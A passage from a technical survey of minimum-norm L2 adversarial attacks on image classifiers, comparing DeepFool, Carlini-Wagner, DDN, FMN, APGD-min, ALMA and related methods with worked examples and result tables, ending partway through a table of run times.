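That smallest value varies greatly from picture to picture. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best C for each digit ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The one-dimensional formula suggests a reason: the threshold 2m/g² equals twice the distance to the boundary divided by g, so it rises when the boundary is farther away or the margin falls more slowly.

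The attack therefore searches for C separately for each picture. It tries a larger value after a failed run and a smaller one after a success, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of C in their comparison of losses, with 10,000 steps for each. Rony and colleagues used 9 values with up to 10,000 steps each, or 90,000 gradients per picture, although early stopping reduced the average on MNIST to about 54,000. Many of these steps were a precaution, since Adam got to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but running 1,000 steps for each of 9 values would still take 9,000 gradients.

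*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing C to save time. Rony and colleagues tried this with a limit of 100 steps. Their *Supplementary material for Decoupling Direction and Norm* reports that they first had to choose among 35 combinations of C and step size for each dataset, and that the best fixed C was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for MNIST and ImageNet. Even then, the attack reached the hardest target class for only 31.7% of MNIST digits, while the full search reached it for all of them.

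### DeepFool

*DeepFool* does not use the weight. At the current picture xᵢ, it applies the first-order distance formula from the previous section to each rival class, then takes the shortest step that would reach the nearest boundary if the logits were linear. It recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. At the end it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it.

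The formula gives both the direction and the length of each step, so DeepFool doesn't have to search for either. In the paper's experiments, DeepFool usually changed the label in fewer than three iterations, though each iteration needs a gradient for every class it considers. On the small MNIST network, DeepFool took 0.11 seconds, while L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds and produced somewhat longer perturbations.

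With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding a point where the margin is zero, and that point need not be the nearest one to the original picture x. Each step is the shortest one from the current point xᵢ, not from x, and no later step pulls the perturbed picture back towards x. The DeepFool paper calls the algorithm greedy and says it "is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation".

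The curved boundary from the previous section, with margin 1 − a − b², shows how this happens. At the starting point (0, 0.1), the margin is 0.99 and its gradient is (−1, −0.2). DeepFool's first step goes to about (0.95, 0.29), where the margin is −0.04. The label has changed, so the attack stops after one step of length 0.97, although the nearest boundary point is 0.78 from the start. Trimming the step back to the boundary shortens it only to 0.94, so most of the excess length comes from the step's direction and a little from overshooting.

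Both errors occur on real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how many still fooled a ResNet-18. The rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas it would have dropped as soon as the shrinking began if the perturbations had ended at the boundary. They also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, DeepFool converges to the boundary, but the proof does not cover whether the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at that point.

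### Weak results on robust networks

The errors matter most when researchers use DeepFool to judge a defence. Rony and colleagues attacked undefended networks, networks trained with the Madry defence (adversarial training with fixed-budget attacks) and networks trained on DDN's examples. The table gives the average norm of successful attacks and the robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

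| Network | Mean norm, DeepFool | Mean norm, Carlini-Wagner | Robust accuracy, DeepFool | Robust accuracy, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.97 | 1.40 | 81.8% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, Madry | 4.96 | 2.08 | 93.1% | 73.0% |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 3.94 | 2.52 | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.51 | 0.13 | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry | 1.49 | 0.69 | 64.7% | 57.1% |
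| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 1.53 | 0.89 | 69.9% | 67.9% |

On MNIST, DeepFool ranks the two defences in the wrong order, with the Madry network slightly ahead of the DDN-trained network. The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the DDN-trained network ahead by 15 percentage points.

Rony and colleagues remark that DeepFool seems to do worse against adversarially trained networks. That holds for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 DeepFool does worst relative to Carlini-Wagner on the undefended network, a deep WRN-28-10, where its perturbations are almost four times as long. On a smaller undefended CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, they are only 16% longer. Depth therefore probably matters as well as training, which fits the poor alignment that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found on deeper networks.

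The ranking of DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack also differs between papers. On the undefended Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner reported an average norm of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack. Rony and colleagues, using different implementations and pictures, reported 0.38 for DeepFool and 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is not always a reliable reference either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested it and DeepFool on an MNIST network trained with interval bound propagation, which bounds the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of digits, but its median perturbation norm was 5.31, while other attacks had medians below 1.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 90,000 gradient computations per digit and succeeded on 4.63% of them. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, it succeeded almost every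 time, but its median norm was 1.17, compared with 0.80 for the best attack they tried.

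## How does an attack work when it updates direction and norm separately?

DDN sets the length of each perturbation in advance, so the gradient can change only the direction, and there is no weight C to search for. It shortens the perturbation slightly whenever the network misclassifies the perturbed picture and lengthens it slightly whenever the network classifies it correctly. Shortening pulls the picture back towards the original, which DeepFool does not do.

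### One iteration, line by line

Rony and colleagues start from the original picture x, with δ = 0 and ε = 1. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on x + δ, note its prediction, and compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input.
2. Divide g by its L2 norm, multiply it by a step size α, and add the result to δ.
3. If the prediction in line 1 was correct, multiply ε by 1 + γ. If it was wrong, multiply ε by 1 − γ.
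4. Rescale δ to length ε.
5. Clip x + δ so that every value lies between 0 and 1.
6. Round every value to the nearest of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

After K iterations, the attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. It has to record its successes as it runs, because the last image it tries may well fail to change the label.

Leaving out clipping and rounding, and writing ĝ for the gradient divided by its norm, lines 2 to 4 amount to

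δ_new = ε_new (δ + αĝ) / ‖δ + αĝ‖₂.

Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, since the forward pass for the gradient also gives the prediction for line 3. That prediction is for the picture before the step, so the first iteration raises ε to 1 + γ whenever the network classifies the original correctly. The targeted version subtracts the gradient of the target class's cross-entropy instead, and succeeds only if the network predicts the target label.

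If DDN kept ε fixed and projected δ back only when it left the ball of radius ε, it would become projected gradient descent, a standard fixed-budget attack. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) call the L2 version PGD₂ in *Walking on the Edge*. They describe running it at many values of ε as effective but computationally intensive, whereas DDN changes ε within a single run.

### The default settings

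Rony and colleagues used ε₀ = 1 and γ = 0.05 in every experiment, with 100, 300 or 1,000 iterations. Foolbox, a software library of attacks, has the same two defaults and 100 iterations. The step size α starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 along a cosine curve. In the form that Pintor and colleagues give for such schedules, this is

αₖ = 0.01 + ½(1 − 0.01)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

In a run of 100 iterations, α is 0.855 after 25, 0.505 after 50 and 0.155 after 75.

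The value of γ comes from the way computers store images. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one value by one level and has norm 1/255. Because the attack rounds its pictures, Rony and colleagues require that it be able to bring ε below 1.5/255, or 3/510. If every iteration lowers the norm, K iterations take it from ε₀ to ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ, which gives

ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ < 3/510, or γ > 1 − (3/(510ε₀))^(1/K).

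With ε₀ = 1 and K = 100, the bound is 0.0501, which they round to 0.05. The rounded value is slightly too small, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.00592, just above the required 3/510, or 0.00588. The rule ensures only that the norm can fall far enough in K steps. To find that one-value change, the attack would also need the right direction.

A run of 1,000 iterations would satisfy the rule with γ just above 0.005, but Rony and colleagues used 0.05 there too. In short runs, 0.05 is too small, because 20 iterations can't bring ε below 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The rule would give a γ of about 0.23 for a run of that length. Zhang and colleagues ran DDN with its default γ on a CIFAR-10 network and measured an average norm of 0.63 after 20 iterations and 0.21 after 100. Since 0.21 is well below the 0.36 limit for 20 iterations, at least part of the gap between the two norms must come from γ and not from poor directions.

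### Step size and gradient length

DDN separates the length of each step from the length of the gradient, as many attacks do. To solve a different problem, it also separates the norm of the perturbation from its direction, which gives the attack its name.

Dividing the gradient by its norm prevents small gradients from shrinking the attack's steps where the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat. Zhang and colleagues describe this loss as "mostly flat in the class region". Suppose a two-class network has a starting margin of 10 and a margin gradient of length 5 everywhere, so the boundary is 2 away. The length of the loss gradient is then 5 times the probability of the wrong class. The last column of the table shows how far plain gradient steps would go if every gradient were multiplied by about 4,400 to give the first step a length of 1.

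| Margin | Probability of true class | Length of loss gradient | Length of plain step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00023 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 147 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 5,900 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 11,000 |

A factor suited to the boundary does no better. If it gives a step of length 1 there, the first step has length 0.00009, and the attack needs about 2,200 steps to cover the distance of 2, compared with two steps when each has a fixed length of 1.

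Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so in a penalty method it can outweigh the norm term and push the image far past the boundary. Rony and colleagues point out that this isn't a problem in DDN, because the norm depends on the prediction, not on the value of the loss.

Normalising the gradient doesn't work when the gradient is zero, as it often is on distilled networks. It also discards information about the distance to the boundary. DeepFool takes longer steps when it estimates that the boundary is farther away, while DDN changes its norm by 5% whether the boundary is near or far.

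### What rescaling does to a step

Line 4 of the algorithm separates direction from norm. To see how, split a step of length α into a radial part, which points along δ, and a part perpendicular to δ. If θ is the angle between the step and δ, these parts have lengths α cos θ and α sin θ. The radial part would lengthen δ (or shorten it, if θ is more than 90 degrees), but the rescaling then sets the length to the new ε regardless. All that remains of the step is a turn through an angle φ, where

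tan φ = α sin θ / (ε + α cos θ)

and ε is the length of δ before the step. A step straight along δ has θ = 0, so it turns nothing and the rescaling cancels it completely.

The radial part still affects how far the perturbation turns, because it appears in the denominator. If δ = (1, 0) and the step is (0.6, 0.8), their sum is (1.6, 0.8), a turn of 27 degrees. The perpendicular part alone would give (1, 0.8), a turn of 39 degrees. An outward step therefore turns the perturbation less than its perpendicular part alone would, and the difference disappears as α becomes small compared with ε.

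The formula also shows why α has to fall during the run. When α equals ε, as it nearly does at the start, the new direction lies halfway between the old one and the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the boundary of an undefended network may be only about 0.13 away, and ε takes 40 iterations to fall from 1 to that distance. By then α is 0.66, so if the gradient is 60 degrees away from δ, a single step turns δ by 51 degrees, most of the way to the gradient. At the end of the run, when α is 0.01, a gradient at the same angle turns δ by less than 4 degrees.

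### Rescaling and projection

Rony and colleagues call line 4 a projection onto a sphere. PGD₂ instead projects onto the ball, the sphere together with its inside. For a point v outside the ball, the two operations give the same result. By the triangle inequality, every point w in the ball satisfies

‖v − w‖₂ ≥ ‖v‖₂ − ‖w‖₂ ≥ ‖v‖₂ − ε,

and the rescaled point εv/‖v‖₂ lies at exactly that distance, so it is the nearest point of the ball.

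Projection and rescaling differ only for points inside the sphere of radius ε. If ε = 1, projection leaves (0.3, 0.4) where it is, while rescaling moves it out to (0.6, 0.8). DDN can produce such points late in a run. Suppose a perturbation of length 1.45 has just failed, and the next norm should be 1.52. With α = 0.01, the step can bring the length to 1.46 at most. Projection would leave it there, so the norm could grow only as fast as the gradient steps allowed, while rescaling takes it to 1.52 at once. When α is larger than γε and the step points outwards along δ, the point ends up outside the new sphere, so both methods give the same result. Pintor and colleagues object to constant rescaling mainly because it causes problems under norms other than L2.

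### A worked example

Take a two-class network whose margin depends on the perturbation as

m(δ) = 1 − 0.5δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ − δ₂²,

and leave out pixel limits and rounding. The cross-entropy gradient then has the direction (0.5, 0.1 + 2δ₂). At the starting point this is (0.5, 0.1), which after normalising becomes (0.98, 0.20). Following that direction in a straight line, an attack would reach the boundary at a distance of 1.73. DeepFool would stop after one step of length 1.96.

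The nearest boundary point is (0.24, 0.89), at a distance of 0.92. Its direction is 75 degrees from the δ₁ axis, while the first gradient is only 11 degrees from that axis, so DDN has to turn its perturbation by 64 degrees. The table shows DDN's progress with γ = 0.05 and α fixed at 1, which is roughly the value α has early in a long run.

| Iteration | Norm ε | δ | Angle from δ₁ axis | Margin | Label changed |
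|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (1.03, 0.21) | 11° | 0.42 | no |
| 2 | 1.103 | (0.97, 0.52) | 28° | 0.19 | no |
| 3 | 1.158 | (0.80, 0.84) | 46° | −0.18 | yes |
| 4 | 1.100 | (0.56, 0.94) | 59° | −0.27 | yes |
| 5 | 1.045 | (0.41, 0.96) | 67° | −0.23 | yes |
| 6 | 0.993 | (0.31, 0.94) | 72° | −0.14 | yes |
| 7 | 0.943 | (0.26, 0.90) | 74° | −0.04 | yes |
| 8 | 0.896 | (0.24, 0.86) | 75° | 0.05 | no |
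| 9 | 0.941 | (0.25, 0.91) | 75° | −0.04 | yes |

The second iteration starts at (1.03, 0.21), where the gradient has the direction (0.5, 0.51), or (0.70, 0.72) at unit length. Adding this unit vector to the starting point gives (1.73, 0.92), which has length 1.96. Because the first picture did not fool the network, the attack raises ε from 1.05 to 1.103 and rescales the vector to that length, which gives (0.97, 0.52).

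Between the third and fourth iterations, the perturbation gets shorter, yet the margin falls further below zero because the better direction more than offsets the lost length. Improvements in direction continue to allow shorter perturbations until the direction is nearly right. After seven iterations, the best norm is 0.94, about 2% above the minimum.

These numbers follow the written description and illustration in the DDN paper, where each step starts from the rescaled perturbation. The paper's pseudocode is slightly different. It rescales only the image given to the network, while the unscaled δ keeps accumulating steps. Liu and Cao repeat the pseudocode version in *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, and Zhang and colleagues give the version in the written description.

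In this example, an unscaled sum turns more slowly because it keeps the full weight of the early, misleading gradients. After seven iterations it has reached 61 degrees instead of 74, the seventh picture fails, and the best norm is 0.99.

### Oscillation at the boundary

From the seventh iteration on, the direction hardly changes and the norm goes up and down. Rony and colleagues describe what happens when the sphere of radius ε touches the boundary at a tangent. The gradient there points along δ, as the tangency condition requires, so the step is purely radial and the rescaling cancels it. Only the norm still changes. A failure followed by a success multiplies it by

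(1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ²,

which is 0.9975 for γ = 0.05. Each success is therefore 0.25% shorter than the one before it. If a failure divided by 1 − γ instead of multiplying by 1 + γ, the norm would return to the same two values for ever.

Suppose the boundary is 0.400 away in the current direction and the first success has norm 0.420. The next norm, 0.399, fails, and the one after, 0.419, succeeds. The norm takes 38 iterations after the first success to fall to 0.4005. In the worked example, the same process reduces the norm from 0.943 at iteration 7 to 0.922 at iteration 25. The next attempt, at 0.920, has to fail because it is shorter than the true minimum.

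If the direction stays fixed, the excess length takes about 2/γ iterations to fall from γ to about γ². For γ = 0.05, that is 40 iterations, a large part of a 100-iteration run. With a smaller γ, the attack would end closer to the boundary but would take longer both to get near it and to settle there. Liu and Cao argue that the constant factor slows the attack for this reason.

### Clipping and rounding change the norm

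DDN clips after it rescales, so the perturbation it tests may not have the norm set in line 3. For the image x = (0.1, 0.9) and the perturbation −(0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4, clipping leaves −(0.1, 0.32), which has length 0.335, but the stored ε is still 0.4.

If this picture succeeds, line 3 lowers ε to 0.38. If we ignore the gradient step, rescaling the clipped perturbation to 0.38 and clipping again gives −(0.1, 0.363), which has length 0.376. This is 12% longer than the clipped perturbation was before rescaling, although the rule is meant to shorten it. This probably happens most on MNIST, where many pixels are already fully black or white. It wastes iterations but does not distort the reported result, because the attack selects the shortest successful perturbation using the actual distance between the two pictures.

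Zhang and colleagues summarise DDN differently, with the new radius set to 1 + γ or 1 − γ times the current actual distance. This rule would prevent the mismatch, but their summary is best read as shorthand, because under this rule the attack could never leave the original picture, where the distance is zero.

Rounding can increase or decrease the norm, because a change of 0.6 of a level becomes a full level and a change of 0.4 of a level disappears. On large pictures, rounding can erase most of a small perturbation. If a perturbation changed all 268,203 values of an ImageNet picture equally, rounding would erase it completely at any norm below about 1.02. Each change that survives rounding is at least one level, so a rounded perturbation of norm 0.7 can change at most 12% of the picture's values.

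Rounding in every iteration lets later steps correct the errors it introduces. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with their own attack, which moves along the decision boundary. With 100 gradient computations, the average norm was 1.43 when they rounded once at the end and 0.32 when they rounded in every iteration. They did not vary the rounding in DDN, but DDN is also iterative and should benefit for the same reason.

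Zhang and colleagues estimate, however, that rounding will probably cancel an update shorter than 0.1. In a 100-iteration run of DDN, α is below 0.1 for about the last fifth of the iterations, so many of these late steps may have no effect if each one starts from the rounded picture. The pseudocode version has an advantage because it adds up the steps before rounding.

### What remains unproved

Rony and colleagues give no proof that DDN converges to the nearest misclassified point, or even to a local minimum. Because γ is constant, the norm keeps changing at every step, so the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found during the run.

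Symmetry can also make DDN settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest. With the margin 1 − δ₁ − δ₂² from the discussion of tangency, DDN starts on the δ₁ axis and never leaves it, because the gradient there has no δ₂ component. It returns a perturbation of norm 1.001, although the nearest boundary points are 0.87 away. Exact symmetry is unlikely in a real image, but a boundary with several local minima of distance can cause a similar error. Running DDN again gives the same result because the algorithm has no randomness.

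With three or more classes, the gradient steps may also lead to the point of highest cross-entropy on the sphere when that point is classified correctly but others on the sphere are not. DDN would then raise the norm even though the current norm is large enough for a misclassification.

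## What did later attacks keep from this method, and what did they change?

Some later attacks keep DDN's central idea of lengthening the perturbation after a failure and shortening it after a success, but change how they choose the first length and how they settle at the boundary. Others go back to a weighted penalty but adjust the weight at every step, and still others build on DeepFool's geometry.

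### Fast Minimum-Norm

The closest relative of DDN is the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021. It also updates ε and δ separately, with one gradient per iteration, but it lowers the logit margin m instead of raising the cross-entropy. Each iteration first sets ε by one of three rules:

- If the network classifies x + δ correctly and the attack has had no success yet, ε becomes ‖δ‖₂ + m(x + δ)/‖∇m(x + δ)‖₂.
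- If the network classifies x + δ correctly but the attack has succeeded before, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the network misclassifies x + δ, ε becomes (1 − γ)ε or the length of the shortest success, whichever is smaller.

The attack then moves δ a distance α against the margin's gradient, projects it onto the ball of radius ε and clips the picture.

FMN's first rule sets ε to the length of the current perturbation plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. DDN starts at ε = 1 for every picture, so it takes 40 iterations to reduce ε to 0.13 when the boundary is that far away. FMN would set ε to 0.13 in its first iteration if the margin were linear over that distance.

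On a curved boundary, FMN's first estimate of the distance can be worse than DDN's fixed starting value. In the worked example of the previous section, the nearest boundary point is 0.92 away, but FMN's first estimate is 1.96, the same as DeepFool's first step. With α fixed at 1, the first perturbation is (0.98, 0.20), which fails. The second estimate is 1 + 0.45/0.70 = 1.64, and a perturbation of that length succeeds. From there ε falls by 5% per iteration, and FMN first gets below 0.95 at iteration 13. DDN took seven iterations because its starting value of 1 happened to be close to the true distance.

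FMN also lowers γ along a cosine curve, whereas DDN does this only for α. With a constant γ of 0.05, DDN's norm keeps crossing the boundary in steps of about 5%. If γ instead falls from 0.05 to zero over 100 iterations, it is 0.007 after 75 and 0.001 after 90, so the late steps are tiny. However, the decay also limits how far ε can move. A hundred decreases in a row would reduce ε only to about 8% of its starting value, compared with 0.6% with a constant γ. A decaying γ therefore needs a reasonable starting ε, which the linear estimate usually provides.

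FMN projects δ onto the ball of radius ε instead of rescaling it, so ε is only an upper limit on δ's length. When a perturbation well inside the ball succeeds, the third rule immediately cuts ε to that perturbation's length.

The linear estimate also requires a loss with a known value at the boundary, which cross-entropy doesn't have. Pintor and colleagues justify the logit difference differently, saying that saturation affects it less. The logit difference also avoids the problem that cross-entropy causes for DDN when there are three or more classes.

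FMN can start from a picture of another class instead of x. It then runs ten steps of binary search on the line between the two pictures to locate a boundary crossing to within 1/1,024 of the distance between them. The remaining iterations refine that crossing.

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable. For each combination, it runs the attack with a few trial settings and records the median perturbation norm. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is, and uses it to choose the next settings to try. It repeats the tuning for each network because the best settings can differ between them.

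Their version drops the linear estimate and starts with ε = ∞, so no limit applies at first. With any loss other than the margin, the estimate would need an extra backward pass to compute the margin's gradient. In their preliminary experiments, the estimate saved queries early in the run but hardly changed the final result.

### A fixed-budget attack with a moving radius

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of projected gradient descent that needs no hand-picked step size. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes APGD as combining an adaptive step-size schedule with momentum over a fixed number of iterations. Like other attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε, APGD has to run again at other values of ε to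 find a minimum-norm perturbation.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD to find small perturbations in a single run. Their attack, APGD-min, sets the radius ε as FMN does. Each picture has its own radius, which starts at a linear estimate. After a success it shrinks towards the length of the best adversarial perturbation found so far, and after a failure it expands. The rate of these changes decays along a cosine curve. APGD-min also changes its step size in proportion to ε, and at certain checkpoints it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

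Scaling the step size with ε probably makes the search for a direction steadier. DDN's step size α follows a fixed schedule, so if ε drops faster than α, a single step can replace most of the old direction. APGD-min keeps the ratio of step size to ε the same when ε changes, and reduces it only at checkpoints.

One version of APGD-min uses cross-entropy and another uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Apart from its sign, the DLR is the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has logit 2 and the others have 1 and 0, the ratio is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.5, so a defence can't flatten this loss just by scaling up the logits, the way defensive distillation flattened the softmax.

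### Penalties with a moving weight

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony and colleagues went back to the penalty method. DDN works only for L2, whereas a penalty can accompany almost any differentiable measure of distance, including LPIPS and a standard measure of colour difference. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

D(δ) + P(h, ρ, μ),

where D is the chosen distance, h is the DLR with the sign that makes it negative for a misclassified picture, and P is a penalty that increases with h. The multiplier μ plays the part of Carlini and Wagner's weight C, and ρ controls how quickly the penalty steepens as h rises.

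ALMA changes μ in every iteration, using the slope of the penalty at the current h. For the penalty function that Rony and colleagues chose, the slope is

μ̂ = μ + 2μρh + ½ρ²h² when h ≥ 0, and μ̂ = μ/(1 − ρh)² when h < 0.

When μ and ρ are at their starting values of 1, the slope at h = 0.5 is 2.125, so the weight on misclassification rises. At h = −0.5 the slope is 0.44, so the weight falls and D has more influence. On the boundary, where h = 0, the slope equals μ, so the weight does not change.

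μ settles at a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the two terms balance exactly on the boundary. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with squared length and the plain margin in place of the DLR, the margin starts at 2 and falls at rate 5. At the boundary, where δ = 0.4, the slope of the squared length is 0.8 and the margin term pulls outwards with strength 5μ, so they balance at μ = 0.16. This is also the smallest C that works for Carlini and Wagner's attack. ALMA therefore tries to find in one run the weight that their attack looks for over many runs.

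A textbook augmented Lagrangian method minimises almost to convergence before each change of μ. This is too slow for an attack with a few hundred iterations, so ALMA updates δ and μ together. But μ then tends to spike, and at each spike the penalty dominates and drives the perturbation outwards. ALMA smooths the multiplier with a moving average:

μ_new = βμ + (1 − β)μ̂.

Rony and colleagues set β to 0.9 for runs of 1,000 iterations and 0.5 for runs of 100. At β = 0.9, the first update in the example above raises μ from 1 to 1.11 instead of 2.125. Rony and colleagues illustrate the effect with one MNIST digit, for which the final norm was 1.71 with smoothing and 2.13 without. This comparison shows that spikes can do harm, but one digit is not enough to estimate how much smoothing helps on average.

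Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies the other parameter, ρ, by 1.2, but only if it has found no adversarial example and h has not dropped by at least 5%. A larger ρ makes success more likely but generally leads to a longer perturbation.

ALMA chooses its initial step size so that the first step brings the distance D to a preset value, typically a tenth of the expected final distance. The step size stays constant until the first success, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. The optimiser, RMSProp with momentum, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's usual size, so the steps generally don't point along the gradient.

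Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the same balance as a game between two players. One player changes δ to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖₂ + λ₂ log(1 + e^m),

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1. The other player raises λ₂ while the network still classifies the picture correctly and can lower it once the label changes. The weight updates are multiplicative, which keeps both weights positive, and a moving average smooths them. This is primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), and it uses Adam to update δ.

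The second player responds to the network's actual prediction rather than the smooth loss. PDGD therefore uses the same yes-or-no test as DDN, but the result changes a weight, which affects the perturbation's length only through later gradient steps.

PDGD also starts from a random perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Matyasko and Chau change each value by a random amount of up to 0.25 in either direction, which gives an L2 length of about 8 before clipping. This is about 60 times the distance to the nearest boundary of a typical undefended network, so the attack has to remove nearly all of it. But the random start lets repeated runs reach different local minima, whereas DDN gives the same result every time.

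In their other attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), the gradient step uses only the loss. A separate operation then shortens the result, v, to

δ_new = (1 − s/‖v‖₂)v, or zero if ‖v‖₂ ≤ s,

where s is the step size times λ₁/λ₂. This takes a fixed amount s off the length and leaves the direction unchanged. For example, with s = 0.1, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.54, 0.72). DDN's rescaling also preserves direction, but it sets the final length outright, while in PDPGD the length still depends on how far the gradient step went.

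### Attacks that use the shape of the boundary

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which builds on DeepFool's linear approximations. Matyasko and Chau explain that FAB projects exactly onto the approximate boundary within the pixel limits, and adds a backward step to reduce the norm. For the earlier picture (0.1, 0.9), such a projection gives the valid perturbation of length 0.437 instead of DeepFool's invalid one of length 0.4. FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit, so it requires a lot of computation when there are many classes.

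In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) start from a misclassified picture far from x instead of from x itself. Their attack, known as Brendel-Bethge, then follows the boundary towards x. They argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable close to the boundary. Each step requires solving a small constrained optimisation problem as well as computing a gradient, and the implementation needs a different solver for each norm.

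SuperDeepFool, the attack of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, corrects DeepFool's direction with one extra operation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the boundary's normal w at the point it has reached, and replaces the perturbation δ by its component along w:

δ_new = (δ·w/‖w‖₂²) w.

With several classes, w is the gradient of the new label's logit minus the gradient of the original label's logit. The projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle between δ and w, so the perturbation never gets longer. If the shortened perturbation no longer fools the network, the attack runs DeepFool again and repeats the projection.

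In the same worked example, DeepFool stops at (1.92, 0.38), which has length 1.96 and lies 11 degrees from the δ₁ axis. The gradient of the margin at that point gives w the direction (0.50, 0.87). Projecting the perturbation onto w gives (0.64, 1.12), which has length 1.29 and lies 60 degrees from the axis. This point is still misclassified, so the algorithm as written stops. Shortening the perturbation to the boundary would reduce its length to 0.95, 3% above the minimum, so one projection has corrected most of the error in direction.

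Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried alternating DeepFool steps and projections in other proportions on CIFAR-10. One DeepFool step followed by one projection gave a median perturbation norm of 0.13, and one step followed by three projections gave 0.14. Running DeepFool until the label changed and then projecting once gave 0.10. They suggest that repeated projections may undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary, since each one shortens the perturbation. They also prove that projections alone can shrink it to zero.

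### Which attacks separate direction from norm?

An attack separates direction from norm if it stores a perturbation norm that it adjusts directly after each success or failure, and if the gradient step can't take the perturbation beyond that norm. DDN, FMN and APGD-min all do this, but FMN and APGD-min do so fully only after their first success. Until then, they set the radius using a linear estimate that depends on the gradient's norm.

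| Attack | Direction of a step | What sets the norm | Length of a step | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | Cross-entropy gradient | ε, reached exactly before clipping | α, on a cosine curve | Yes |
| FMN | Margin gradient | ε, as an upper limit | α, on a cosine curve | Yes |
| APGD-min | Cross-entropy or DLR gradient, with momentum | ε, as an upper limit | Proportional to ε, halved at checkpoints | Yes |
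| PDPGD | Gradient of the loss alone, through Adam | Gradient step, then shrinkage by s | Adam with a decaying rate | Partly |
| PDGD | Gradient of norm plus weighted loss, through Adam | Balance between λ₁ and λ₂ | Adam with a decaying rate | No |
| ALMA | Gradient of distance plus penalty, through RMSProp | Balance set by μ and ρ | RMSProp; rate decays after first success | No |
| FAB | Towards the linearised boundary, within pixel limits | Projection and backward step | Linear distance estimate | No |
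| Brendel-Bethge | Along the boundary towards x | Progress along the boundary | Solution of a small optimisation problem | No |
| SuperDeepFool | Margin gradient, then the boundary's normal | Projection onto the normal | Linear distance estimate | No |

Normalising the gradient controls only the length of a step. PGD₂ normalises every gradient but keeps ε fixed. ALMA and PDGD rescale each coordinate of the gradient, and the perturbation's length still depends on the balance between the two terms of their objective.

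An attack can be useful without separating direction from norm. When Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to assemble L2 ensembles from a pool of attacks, it selected ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min and assigned no queries to DDN or FMN. The procedure picks attacks for what they add to those already chosen, so DDN and FMN could be left out without being weak on their own.

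## How much computation does the separation save?

On undefended image classifiers, 100 steps of DDN find perturbations about as short as those from a full Carlini-Wagner search, which computes hundreds of times as many gradients. The saving is much smaller when the Carlini-Wagner attack is also limited to a small number of gradient computations, and several later attacks match DDN with the same amount of computation.

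### The original experiment

Rony and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack both in full, with its search over C, and in a short version with one fixed C and at most 100 steps. The mean norm covers successful attacks only. For the median, they set the norm of each failed attack to the distance between the image and a uniform grey one. Run times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card.

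| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean norm | Median norm | Gradients per image | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, short | 99.4% | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
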